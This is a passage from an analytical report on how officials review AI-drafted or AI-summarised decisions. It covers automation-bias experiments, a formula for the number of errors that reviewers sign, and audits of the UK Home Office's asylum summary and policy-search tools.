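| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
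| Chain of companies that owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 128 | 70 |

Students with the assistant raised 58 fewer false alarms but missed only 8 fewer defects, 6 of them on a single requirement. Fewer false alarms mainly benefit the debt buyer, which would otherwise have to amend its papers in sound cases, whereas a missed defect can leave a borrower with a judgment that the law does not allow.

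It is uncertain whether court staff would improve in the same way. Los Angeles staff raise few objections. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on these grounds, although the researchers found serious defects in six. The biggest gain in the trial was a reduction in false alarms, which may not be available to staff who almost never object. However, Worledge and colleagues point out that the students were already inclined to reject cases, so the assistant had less room to improve their detection of defects than it would have in court. Both arguments are plausible, and only a trial with court staff could settle the matter.

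The students also had more than twice as much time as the staff and, unlike them, worked from an explicit checklist, which may improve accuracy by itself. Whenever a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, so students may never have reached a few of the defects counted as missed. Research assistants, who were also law students, wrote the answer key, with a majority of three deciding each point.

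Two older experiments, summarised by the Los Angeles team, tested other roles for the model. In 2024 Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30 per cent without measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting may have done better because it sends the reader back to the original text. In the same year, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz let 59 law students use GPT-4 for drafting assignments. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little.

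### Counting the errors that people sign

An office can estimate how many wrong rulings leave the building from three quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong drafts that reviewers put right, and *f* the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil by changing something that was right. Then:

signed errors = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, and that reviewers correct 40 per cent of those but make 2 per cent of the correct drafts wrong. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong and reviewers correct 40, leaving 60. They also make 18 of the 900 correct drafts wrong. The office therefore signs 78 wrong rulings, or 7.8 per cent, so reviewing every draft has reduced the number of errors by 22, from 100 to 78.

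The inputs below are also invented, except that the second row takes the doctors' rate of correction.

| Wrong drafts (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Good drafts spoiled (*f*) | Wrong rulings signed | Wrong rulings with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 7.8% | 10% |
| 10% | 33% | 2% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 3.2% | 2% |

In the last row, review increases the number of errors. Reviewers reduce errors only if they repair more drafts than they spoil, so *ec* must be larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. With *c* at 40 per cent and *f* at 2 per cent, reviewers would add more errors than they removed if fewer than about 4.8 per cent of drafts were wrong.

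Across the seven requirements in the Los Angeles trial, the assistant's recommendations were wrong about 7.3 per cent of the time on average, and the students who used it were wrong about 6.3 per cent of the time. Human review therefore reduced errors by about a seventh. The researchers report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If they caught at least half, they must also have overturned at least about 3 per cent of its correct recommendations, or the final error rate would have been lower. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the students' advantage over the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

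An agency that buys a drafting tool is usually told just the tool's accuracy, which determines only *e*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, similarly separate three questions in a review of research on judges and risk scores, the computer-generated estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its advice changes a judge's decisions. A tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore it.

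The formula also counts a misspelt address and a wrongful refusal as one error each, so an office would need to run it separately for serious mistakes. It treats *c* as fixed, but reviewers who rarely see errors probably stop looking for them, so *c* would fall as the model improved. And it works only where a draft can be right or wrong. It is easy to apply to late appeals, but two careful referees could disagree about whether a parent who answered a call from school was wilfully breaking the rule, and then nobody can say whether the draft was an error.

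### Whose errors get through

People who review advice don't apply the same scepticism to every case. The public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed members of the public predictions about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Two studies showed no sign of automation bias. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence". It made no significant difference whether participants believed the advice came from a person or an algorithm.

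They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade over time, and officials in other countries may never have had it.

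Their test for automation bias is also narrower than it might seem, because it partly measured whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. A referee who trusts a model's draft exactly as much as a colleague's would show no difference on that comparison but could still be signing false findings.

Selective adherence makes an average misleading because the average hides differences between groups. Suppose the warehouse referees catch 40 per cent of the false findings about most claimants but only 20 per cent of those about claimants from a disliked group. With the other invented inputs unchanged, 7.8 per cent of the rulings on most claimants would be wrong, against 9.8 per cent for the disliked group. If the model were equally accurate for both, an audit of its drafts alone would miss this difference.

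In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen showed participants an algorithm's risk scores for defendants. Participants followed the algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried to counter this kind of prejudice through the on-screen display. In their study, 48 people without professional experience decided whether to grant parole. Each worked alone, with a recommendation to grant or deny, and with a recommendation plus a graphic showing how ethnically biased the AI supposedly was. The researchers took real criminal histories from Florida and gave each one to invented Black and white men and women, so that any difference in treatment had to come from the participants.

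Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the graphic than when they decided alone, but the improvement over the plain recommendations was marginal. The researchers had deliberately balanced those recommendations, so much of the benefit may have come from the balanced advice, which a working system might not give. The bias figures in the graphic came from a random number generator rather than a real model. The graphic therefore worked as a prompt to think about bias, and the experiment doesn't show whether accurate information about an agency's own tool would have the same effect.

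Many of the people in these studies had no professional stake in the decision. When Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked at actual pretrial and sentencing decisions, they found that risk scores had changed them modestly at most, and that judges often overrode the advice. Few studies establish when those overrides made decisions better. Judges may know something that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's evident remorse, or may be tired. The review excludes document drafting, and judges may be less willing to override a drafted judgment than a score, because they would have to write a replacement.

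Training may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the general public responded to advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, with high or low confidence. The public changed their answers more often than the cadets in every condition, possibly because cadets learn about automation bias in training. But switching is a mistake only if the advice is worse than the original answer, so switching less often is not necessarily better.

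### Deciding before the draft arrives

If the first answer on the screen pulls people towards it, an obvious remedy is to have them commit to their own answer beforehand. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, which Catalan officials use to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. RisCanvi gives its rating first, and the official then confirms or changes it. Officials disagree with it about 3 per cent of the time.

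In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also received a rating from an invented AI system, which agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. About half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the rest gave their own first.

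In the last case, 66 per cent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the wrong rating. This advantage largely disappeared when the people who judged first also saw the rating and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43 per cent of them were right, compared with 34 per cent of those who had seen the rating from the start, a difference that was not statistically significant.

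Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating. The wrong advice mostly moved people from a clear view to "medium". The AI always said "high" or "low", so everyone who neither followed nor contradicted it must have chosen "medium". That was 32 of the 74 people who judged first and 35 of the 76 who saw the rating first.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers judge nine cases in which the witness statements clearly suggested guilt or innocence. The AI's rating was wrong in three of the cases. In those three, when the witnesses suggested innocence, people who judged before seeing the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and people who had already seen it put it at 28. When the witnesses suggested guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Once everybody had seen the rating, about 30 per cent of each group got all three cases right.

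In the first experiment, seeing the AI's advice first helped when the advice was right. Of those who saw it first, 63 per cent got both straightforward cases right, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged alone. That advantage disappeared in the second experiment, which was larger and used a finer scale. An office that makes its referees decide first may therefore lose some of the benefit of good drafts, but the evidence for that loss is weaker than the evidence that wrong advice does damage.

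Two earlier experiments, as Agudo and colleagues describe them, were more encouraging. In 2019 Green and Chen had participants estimate the probability that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then gave a final one were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's first or not at all. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a plate of food and replace it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who chose before seeing it did better and followed it less than people who saw it first. Buçinca and colleagues call choosing first a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick, habitual reasoning. No group was completely free of automation bias.

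The difference may partly come from how people could answer. Someone who wavers moves a few points on a scale from 0 to 100, but with three options they choose "medium" and are counted as wrong. The warehouse referee has only two possible outcomes unless they reopen the hearing, so nobody knows whether the people who moved to "medium" would return to their first view or accept the draft if they had to make the referee's decision.

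Deciding before reading the draft also takes time. A referee can see in a few seconds that an appeal arrived after the deadline, but to decide whether a breach was wilful, the referee has to read and weigh the testimony, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. Agudo and colleagues would go further and have the person decide, the AI offer a second opinion to catch human errors, and another person or a committee look into any disagreement, but they did not test this arrangement.

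### Reasons, warnings and being held to account

Legislators often want machines to give reasons so that reviewers can judge the results, but experiments on explanations in ordinary prose have been discouraging. Worledge and colleagues cite three studies in which free-form or similar explanations made people more likely to rely on incorrect recommendations. Daish and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and co-authors in which people accepted advice more often when it was explained but did not become more accurate. A drafted ruling is this kind of explanation, since it recommends an outcome and supports it with a page of prose.

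Explanations seem to help when they let the reader check something. In a Tech Policy Press essay, the researcher Nicolas Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to bother. The Los Angeles assistant met the first condition on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact. Students could look at a highlighted quotation much faster than they could find it, and they saved the most time on these requirements.

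However, Mitchell and colleagues report research in which users treated the mere presence of citations, like a fluent style, as a sign that a text was accurate. A timestamp beside the false sentence "The claimant acknowledged the policy" would make the claim easy to check, but a referee who didn't click on it would see a sentence that looked better supported than it would without the timestamp.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted diagnosis by pathologists, the system's advice influenced final judgements more when participants were short of time. Those with more professional experience relied on the advice less, although the paper warns that experienced people may also ignore correct advice. Reliance rose with confidence in the decision, so an agency can't assume that its most confident reviewers check most carefully.

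In the experiments behind *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, lay participants did a simulated medical task with a biased AI, and a warning about possible errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. It didn't matter whether the AI tended to raise false alarms or to miss cases. The researchers suspect that participants saw no difference between the two errors, whereas a doctor would. A benefits officer might also care more about one than the other, since a wrongful refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay rent. The participants had read the warning shortly before the task, so the effect may be weaker for a referee who sees the same notice above every draft for years.

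The oldest study here, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), examined whether people who expect to answer for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), it found that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces the bias. The International AI Safety Report also lists accountability, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that seem to affect the strength of automation bias.

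The effect of accountability depends on what people think they are accountable for. The participants felt accountable for their decisions, whereas the warehouse referee answers to a manager for a monthly speed target. The appeals board also holds the referee accountable for the decision, but only if the worker appeals, and perhaps months later. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a speed target will make anyone check more carefully, and the pathology results suggest that it will make them check less carefully.

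*Computer Says No* proposes putting officials in direct contact with the people affected by a system's suggestions, so that they feel accountable to someone in particular. The warehouse referee had met the worker and still signed the false sentence, so contact alone may not be enough if the draft arrives after the memory has faded. The paper also cites a 2021 laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which implies that people find it easier to shift the blame for a bad result when they delegate a task to a machine than when they delegate it to another person. A referee who expects to be able to blame the system for a sentence has less to fear from signing it.

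### After months of helpful answers

The experiments so far lasted a few hours at most, whereas working officials use a tool every day and, if it is usually right, come to see checking it as a waste of time.

In Spatola's experiments, people relied more on the system over time when its format was designed for immediate efficiency, especially when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave incorrect guidance. By his account, an office's output could rise every month while its staff gradually lost the ability to notice a bad draft. His essay gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

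Lisanne Bainbridge described this mechanism in industrial plants in 1983 as the "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the worse prepared they are for the rare times they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. They collect reports of "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

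Their evidence concerns software developers and chatbot users more than officials, and some of it is self-reported. An unemployment referee also keeps some practice that a developer may lose, because the referee still holds hearings and questions witnesses. But the referee no longer writes findings from scratch. A referee hired after the drafting tool arrived may never have done so, and would then have to check drafts without having learned what goes into one.

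If the effect is real, *c* falls over time, and a pilot lasting a few weeks will overestimate it. Familiarity could also raise *c*, since a referee who has seen the tool invent acknowledgements may learn to check for them. But someone has to discover those errors first, and in most offices the referee learns only of errors that a claimant noticed and appealed.

### A ruling, a rule and a planted mistake

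None of these experiments combines all the parts of the warehouse case: a written rule with several elements, a complete drafted ruling, the original evidence, and an official who has to sign. The doctors had drafts but no legal test to apply. The law students applied a legal test, but the assistant gave them a separate recommendation on each requirement, and they did not have to adopt a page of reasons. Agudo's participants and the parole participants were members of the public recruited online, and they received only a rating or a recommendation.

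Agudo and colleagues defend the use of laypeople by citing a 2021 study in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike when working with risk scores. The pathology study, in which experience reduced reliance, and the results from the cadets complicate that defense. Professional status gave the 20 doctors little protection. Expertise seems likely to help when it lets the reviewer see an error on the page, but much less when the error concerns something said weeks earlier.

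The error rates are artificial too. The AI was wrong in one case out of three for Agudo's participants, and in four replies out of 18 for the doctors. If errors were rarer, researchers would have to recruit thousands of people to see enough of them. If a working tool is wrong once in fifty drafts, its reviewers face a different task and may well catch a smaller share of the errors.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that research on legal decisions has concentrated on risk scores because researchers can check whether a defendant returned to court, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure. This difficulty is serious for the parts of a ruling that involve discretion but much smaller for findings of fact. A researcher could give experienced referees the recording of a hearing and a set of drafts, insert a finding the recording doesn't support, such as "The claimant acknowledged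 the policy," into a few of them, and see who opens the recording before signing.

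## Government and court systems in use, and what audits of them found

Offices whose staff already use a model usually learn about it from pilots, staff surveys and spot checks, and seldom from deliberately planted mistakes. There is a lot of such evidence about the UK's asylum service because ministers, campaigners and an independent inspector have all published figures.

### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

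Caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, interview people who claim asylum, compare each account with what the department knows about the applicant's home country, and write a decision. The interview transcript can be 50 pages or longer, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

Asylum Case Summarisation summarises that transcript. Asylum Policy Search is a chat window that draws on the department's country notes and its answers to earlier requests for information. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full note before they rely on it. Neither tool recommends an outcome, so in the warehouse office the first would count as a summariser and the second as a rule-finder, though the second also finds facts about countries.

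It isn't certain which model the tools use. Open Rights Group says it is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the department reaches through Microsoft's cloud service. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) notes that no published government document names the model. An auditor would need to know which version is in use, because an error rate measured on one may not hold for another. The department has also refused to publish the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to put in a summary.

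### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried the tools in four of its decision-making units, two for each tool, and compared caseworkers who had the tool with colleagues who did not.

| Trial | Dates | Caseworkers with the tool | Caseworkers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, first phase | May to June 2024 | 60 | 15 |
| Summaries, second phase | September to October 2024 | 45 | 15 |
| Policy search | October to December 2024 | 50 | 30 |

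The department chose the units because they were available, and its account does not mention assigning staff at random. Caseworkers logged their own cases, recording 334 with a summary and 95 without, then 270 with the search tool and 214 without.

Caseworkers with a summary spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less on the transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Policy search saved a further 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The caseworkers logged these times themselves.

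The logs don't show how a summary saved the 23 minutes. Users said that it refreshed their memory and helped them get oriented in a case, which is plausible for someone who did the interview weeks before. But a caseworker could also save 23 minutes by skimming the pages that the summary seemed to cover. Some users said they saved very little time because the summaries lacked transcript references. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit that choice.

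The pilot's best-known result, that 9 per cent of summaries were faulty, came from technical specialists, senior staff who check casework. They read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the faulty ones, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot's other findings, including the time saved and the effect on decisions, therefore cover only summaries the specialists had already approved. The 23 minutes saved counts only caseworkers' time, and an office that wanted the same protection in daily use would also have to pay for the specialists.

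Ministers and campaigners both repeat that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but the survey behind that figure is too small to justify its wide use. It went out after the first phase, and 26 of the 60 users replied, so 23 per cent is six people. After the second phase only six of the 45 users replied, and the department left their answers out. Of the 26, about two thirds wanted to keep the tool, and 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. The survey on policy search is a little more reliable, with 39 replies from 50 users. Of those 39, 79 per cent were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately, and just over half wanted to go on using it.

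To see whether decisions had got worse, the Home Office checked the quality of a small sample of finished cases, a method called dip sampling. Reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups, and none of the reasons they recorded for not upholding a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office does not say how many decisions they checked.

The recorded reasons are weaker evidence than they seem. If a summary left out an applicant's second arrest and the caseworker then overlooked it, the reviewer would see a refusal that did not address the arrest and would probably mark it as a failure to consider the evidence. The reviewer would have to compare the summary with the transcript to trace the failure to the summary, and nothing suggests that the check included this comparison.

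The department checked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users of the summaries, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But a caseworker who missed something because the summary omitted it would not know, and so would give the same answer.

The Home Office called the pilots small-scale and said the units might not be representative. It wanted the tools' limitations fixed before any full rollout, with continuous monitoring in the early stages and a full evaluation afterwards.

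### The rollout

The policy search tool became available to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. The summary tool followed on 27 April 2026, and parliamentary answers from that month record how much the department knew at launch.

On 20 April, Norris answered a question about error rates with only the pilot's figures, 9 per cent and 23 per cent. A week later the tool was live. Another member of Parliament had asked what would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris pointed to the caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence and to the existing quality checks on interviews and decisions. He said the approach to evaluation and feedback for the summary tool itself "is being set out".

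No replacement had been announced for the specialists who removed one summary in eleven during the pilot. As far as the minister's answers show, a caseworker who opened a summary in May was the first person to check it.

Open Rights Group and two members of Parliament, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, then spent six months trying to find out what had happened, with the MPs putting written questions to ministers. The group published its findings in October, including the first accuracy figures from live use. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the department's subject matter experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22 per cent failed a first assessment. They examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 failed. Illingworth puts the first-stage failures at 45, which matches the reported percentage.

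### What 203 summaries can establish

The second stage is confusing because nobody outside the department knows how the 56 summaries relate to the 45. The 56 can't be the same summaries as the 45, since there are more of them. The result changes a good deal with the interpretation.

| If the second stage was | Summaries that failed | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate exercise, to be left aside | 45 | 22% |
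| A review that replaced the first verdict | 30 | 15% |
| A closer look at summaries that had passed the first | 75 | 37% |

Open Rights Group quotes the first two rates and calls both significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. The last row is calculated from the same numbers and is the least likely, but nothing published rules it out.

If the experts picked the 203 summaries at random, 45 failures would mean that the true failure rate for all summaries in those months probably lay between about 16 and 28 per cent (the 95 per cent range). On the same assumption, 30 failures would give a range of about 10 to 20 per cent. The first range is clearly above the pilot's 9 per cent, and the second is only just above it.

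But the department hasn't published how it chose the 203. The sample would contain too many bad summaries if some of them came from caseworkers' complaints, and too few if the experts took short, simple interviews because those are quicker to mark. Illingworth adds that the marking form is unpublished. A "fail" might mean that the summary lost an account of torture or that it got the name of a town wrong, and the pilot's specialists may have used a more forgiving standard than the experts of 2026. The change of markers may explain some, or even most, of the rise from 9 to 22 per cent.

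Open Rights Group emphasises most that the experts checked just 0.3 per cent of the summaries, 203 out of an estimated 70,000. The estimate looks high, because the whole queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 the previous November, though new claims keep arriving and a case might have more than one summary. If the true total were 20,000, the experts would have checked 1 per cent.

The small percentage of summaries checked hardly affects the estimate of the error rate, since a random sample of 203 reveals about as much about 70,000 summaries as about 20,000. But it matters a great deal for protecting applicants. On Open Rights Group's figures, more than 99 per cent of flawed summaries reached a caseworker without a specialist having looked at them. If 22 per cent of 70,000 summaries had failed the same test, there would have been flawed summaries of about 15,000 people's interviews.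 Open Rights Group is right that this is a weak safeguard, but it goes too far in saying that the summaries have no quality assurance, since without some it would have had no failure rate to report.

The failure rate also measures only errors in the summaries. It estimates *e* in the earlier formula for signed errors, but not *c*, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct. If caseworkers rely on the summary, some refusals are based on a wrong account of the interview, whereas a failed summary may only waste some time if every caseworker reads the whole transcript carefully, as ministers say they must. The department could trace the 45 cases to their decisions to check whether the mistakes carried over, but it has not published any such check.

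Illingworth points out that applicants may correct the record of the interview but not the summary. He also assumes a disputed point when he calls the summary the document that the decision-maker "actually reads". When a member of Parliament asked what process existed to address errors, Norris answered that existing quality control continued, along with data capture and staff feedback.

### Policy search and the question of speed

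Checks on the policy tool seem to have shrunk. In spring 2026 Norris told Parliament that all caseworkers had received comprehensive training before the tool went live, that they could report faults to a dedicated inbox, that the department logged every question they asked, and that expert testing continued. By August a different minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had ended, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

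The remaining safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem. A caseworker will report an answer that looks odd but not one that reads smoothly and is incomplete, and the logs are useful only if someone reads them. The pilot's users could at least follow references to the underlying notes, and they said the tool had given them enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries.

Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made anything faster. By its analysis, the average monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, and the mean wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Staff numbers, targets and the mix of claims also changed, so these figures don't show that the summaries slowed anyone down, but they do show that a saving of 23 minutes has little effect on the total wait. Applicants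 wait for months, mostly in a queue, and quicker reading shortens the queue only if the department has enough people to use the time.

### What an independent inspector found

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who reports to the Home Secretary and whose reports go to Parliament, examined the quality of asylum decisions in the second half of 2025, before the rollout of the summary tool. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) therefore contains little about the summaries, but it describes the people who now read them and the checks on their work.

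Inspectors looked at 102 cases, surveyed staff and spent a week in each of three units. They found that the policy tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied" and that some staff did not know the tool existed. Managers blamed the simultaneous launch of Microsoft's Copilot, a general assistant that the department does not allow in asylum interviews or decisions. Inspectors also found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters anyway. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

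In the survey, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used the official policy search tool, six had used the official summary tool, and 38 had used some other AI tool in interviews or decisions. Not all of the 38 necessarily broke a rule. But an audit of the two official tools would miss any text that came from other tools, and the caseworker's signature would not show which tool had been used.

The survey also asked staff whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information. Among those to whom the question applied, 52 per cent agreed, 15 per cent disagreed and the rest had no view. On productivity, 40 per cent agreed and 28 per cent disagreed. Staff answered about all their AI tools together, and they did so only weeks after policy search had reached every unit.

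Conditions for careful checking were poor. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality target, and 84 per cent of surveyed caseworkers thought senior managers put quantity first. In the year to May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42 per cent, typically after about 11 months in the job. Forty-four per cent of those surveyed had never had a mentor, and 60 per cent disagreed that their training had equipped them to write refusals. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure increased reliance on the system's advice and experience reduced it, so asylum caseworkers seem likely to rely on summaries.

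An expert who checks a summary against its transcript will pass it if the two agree, even if the caseworker never asked an important question. Inspectors saw cases in which caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts. Department policy at the time was to finish an interview in about two hours. Between October 2024 and June 2025, nearly 18 per cent of completed interviews had to be followed by another.

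### How the department marks its own decisions

Ministers answer questions about the tools by pointing to routine quality checks on decisions, which reviewers record in a system called Calibre. The target is to sample 2 per cent of decisions, down from 3.5 per cent. Each sampled decision gets a score from QS1, the best, to QS5. QS1 and QS2 count as satisfactory. QS3 means the decision has at least one significant error. QS4 means it has at least one error serious enough to fail, although the outcome is probably right. QS5 usually means the outcome is probably wrong.

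For the year to October 2025, Tuckett gives these results for 3,040 sampled decisions:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory (QS1 and QS2) | 1,630 | 54% |
| Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct (QS3 and QS4) | 1,224 | 40% |
| Unsatisfactory and wrong (QS5) | 186 | 6% |

The Home Office's target is for 75 per cent of decisions to be satisfactory. Its own analysis of the same year gave 62 per cent, which the inspectors could not reconcile with the 54 per cent in their sample. The Home Office had also proposed to ministers that decisions marked QS3 and QS4 be reported as "correct decisions with errors". This would raise the share of the sample it could call correct from 54 to 94 per cent, with no change in the decisions themselves.

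Senior caseworkers review how well the technical specialists do their job. In the year to October 2025, only 38 per cent of these second checks on decisions had a satisfactory result, and some units had not been doing them. Technical specialists also decided that 9 per cent of the pilot's summaries were faulty. The low result for second checks does not discredit that figure, because the pilot took place earlier and comparing a summary with a transcript is easier than judging a whole decision, but it is a good reason to want to see the pilot's marking form.

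In August and September 2025 the department's Chief Casework Team reviewed 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that in 37 of them (79 per cent) the file did not hold enough evidence to decide. Routine sampling over much the same period found 6 per cent of decisions wrong. Both results can be true, because the team looked only at grants and applied a different test.

The department also learns little from the cases that applicants win. Since it moved to a new case system, it has been unable to tell its units the outcomes of appeals against their decisions, although some had found local workarounds. It hoped to fix this by the end of 2025. A small team reviews some refusals before the appeal hearing, and it attributed 74 per cent of its withdrawals in 2024 to an incorrect or partly flawed decision.

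### Judges who hear the appeals

An asylum applicant who appeals may have their case summarised by AI a second time, for the judge. Judges received a restricted version of Copilot when the tribunal had 104,400 asylum appeals waiting, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to Eastern Eye. They must give their decisions within two weeks of the hearing. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, described the tool producing summaries of findings on the background, the witness statements and the arguments, and said judges would arrive better prepared. In the training materials, it also indexes the parties' bundles of evidence, builds timelines and outlines the case.

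When asked, the courts service said the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, a much narrower use than the one in the training materials. Barristers and AI specialists told Eastern Eye that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring. Eastern Eye's account gives no error rate from either side, so the public evidence on the tribunals' tool does not yet match even the Home Office's 203 summaries.

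The two tools could compound each other's mistakes. Suppose the Home Office's summary drops the second arrest and the refusal letter never mentions it. On appeal, the model lists the disputed issues from the parties' documents, so it may also leave out the arrest unless the applicant's lawyer has raised it. The judge, who has two weeks to decide, would then have a case in which both officials and software had missed the same fact. A judge who reads the transcript would still find the arrest, as would a well-prepared lawyer, but not every applicant has one.

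The model has a larger role in Nevada's unemployment appeals office, where it drafts the ruling and a referee reviews and signs it. Checking a sample of these drafts would take more work than checking a sample of asylum summaries, because the checker would have to compare each finding with the hearing, as in the warehouse case, and then assess whether the law supports the outcome.

### The limits of an office's own evaluation

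The Home Office concluded that its summary tool "did not impact on decision quality", but its pilot was too small to support that. Caseworkers logged 429 cases, in groups of 334 and 95, and reviewers checked only some of them. Even if reviewers had checked every case, and 6 per cent of decisions were wrong without the tool, as in the inspector's table, chance alone could have moved the difference between the groups by about 5 percentage points in either direction. A tool that raised the share of wrong decisions from 6 to 10 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

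Reviewers would need about 2,500 decisions from each group, or 5,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 8 per cent. Routine sampling covered 3,040 decisions in a whole year. No affordable pilot could reliably detect a change that small, but a two-point rise would still affect 200 more people in every 10,000 decisions.

The comparison became even harder after April 2026, because every caseworker now has the tool. The department could compare this year's scores with last year's, but much else has changed, which also weakens Open Rights Group's figures on speed. If the department had given the tool to some units a few months before the others, it would have had thousands of comparable decisions.

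In the Home Office's defence, caseworkers made mistakes before the tool existed, and nobody has published how often an expert would find omissions in a caseworker's own notes of a 50-page transcript. If the figure were 30 per cent, a tool that fails 22 per cent of the time might be an improvement. The team that built the default-judgment assistant with the Los Angeles Superior Court first audited judgments already granted, so it knew what the unaided process got wrong. Unlike the Home Office, however, it tested its tool on law students and not on the court's own staff.

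Even a perfect baseline would not settle who should evaluate the tools against it. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office plans no independent audit of the tools, and neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms. The department told WIRED in October that it regularly monitors both tools and that staff cannot use them in isolation. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up next year's topics, but will not confirm which it is considering until it publishes its priorities.

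## Cases in which the signature was not a review

The Home Office's error rates come from checks that the department chose to run. The failures below came to light because someone outside the office went looking: a doctor who would not accept a $350 bill, reporters who obtained an insurer's spreadsheets, and lawyers who looked up the quotations in a court order. These cases can show in detail how a review breaks down, because disputes bring out documents and explanations that an office normally keeps private. They can't show how often reviews fail, because nobody knows how many faulty orders went unnoticed when no lawyer checked them, and successful reviews rarely make the news.

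The software in the two insurance cases matched codes or forecast a date, which is simpler than drafting a ruling. The cases belong here because in both, the insurer had promised that a clinician would decide, and patients allege that none really did.

### Cigna: fifty claims at a time

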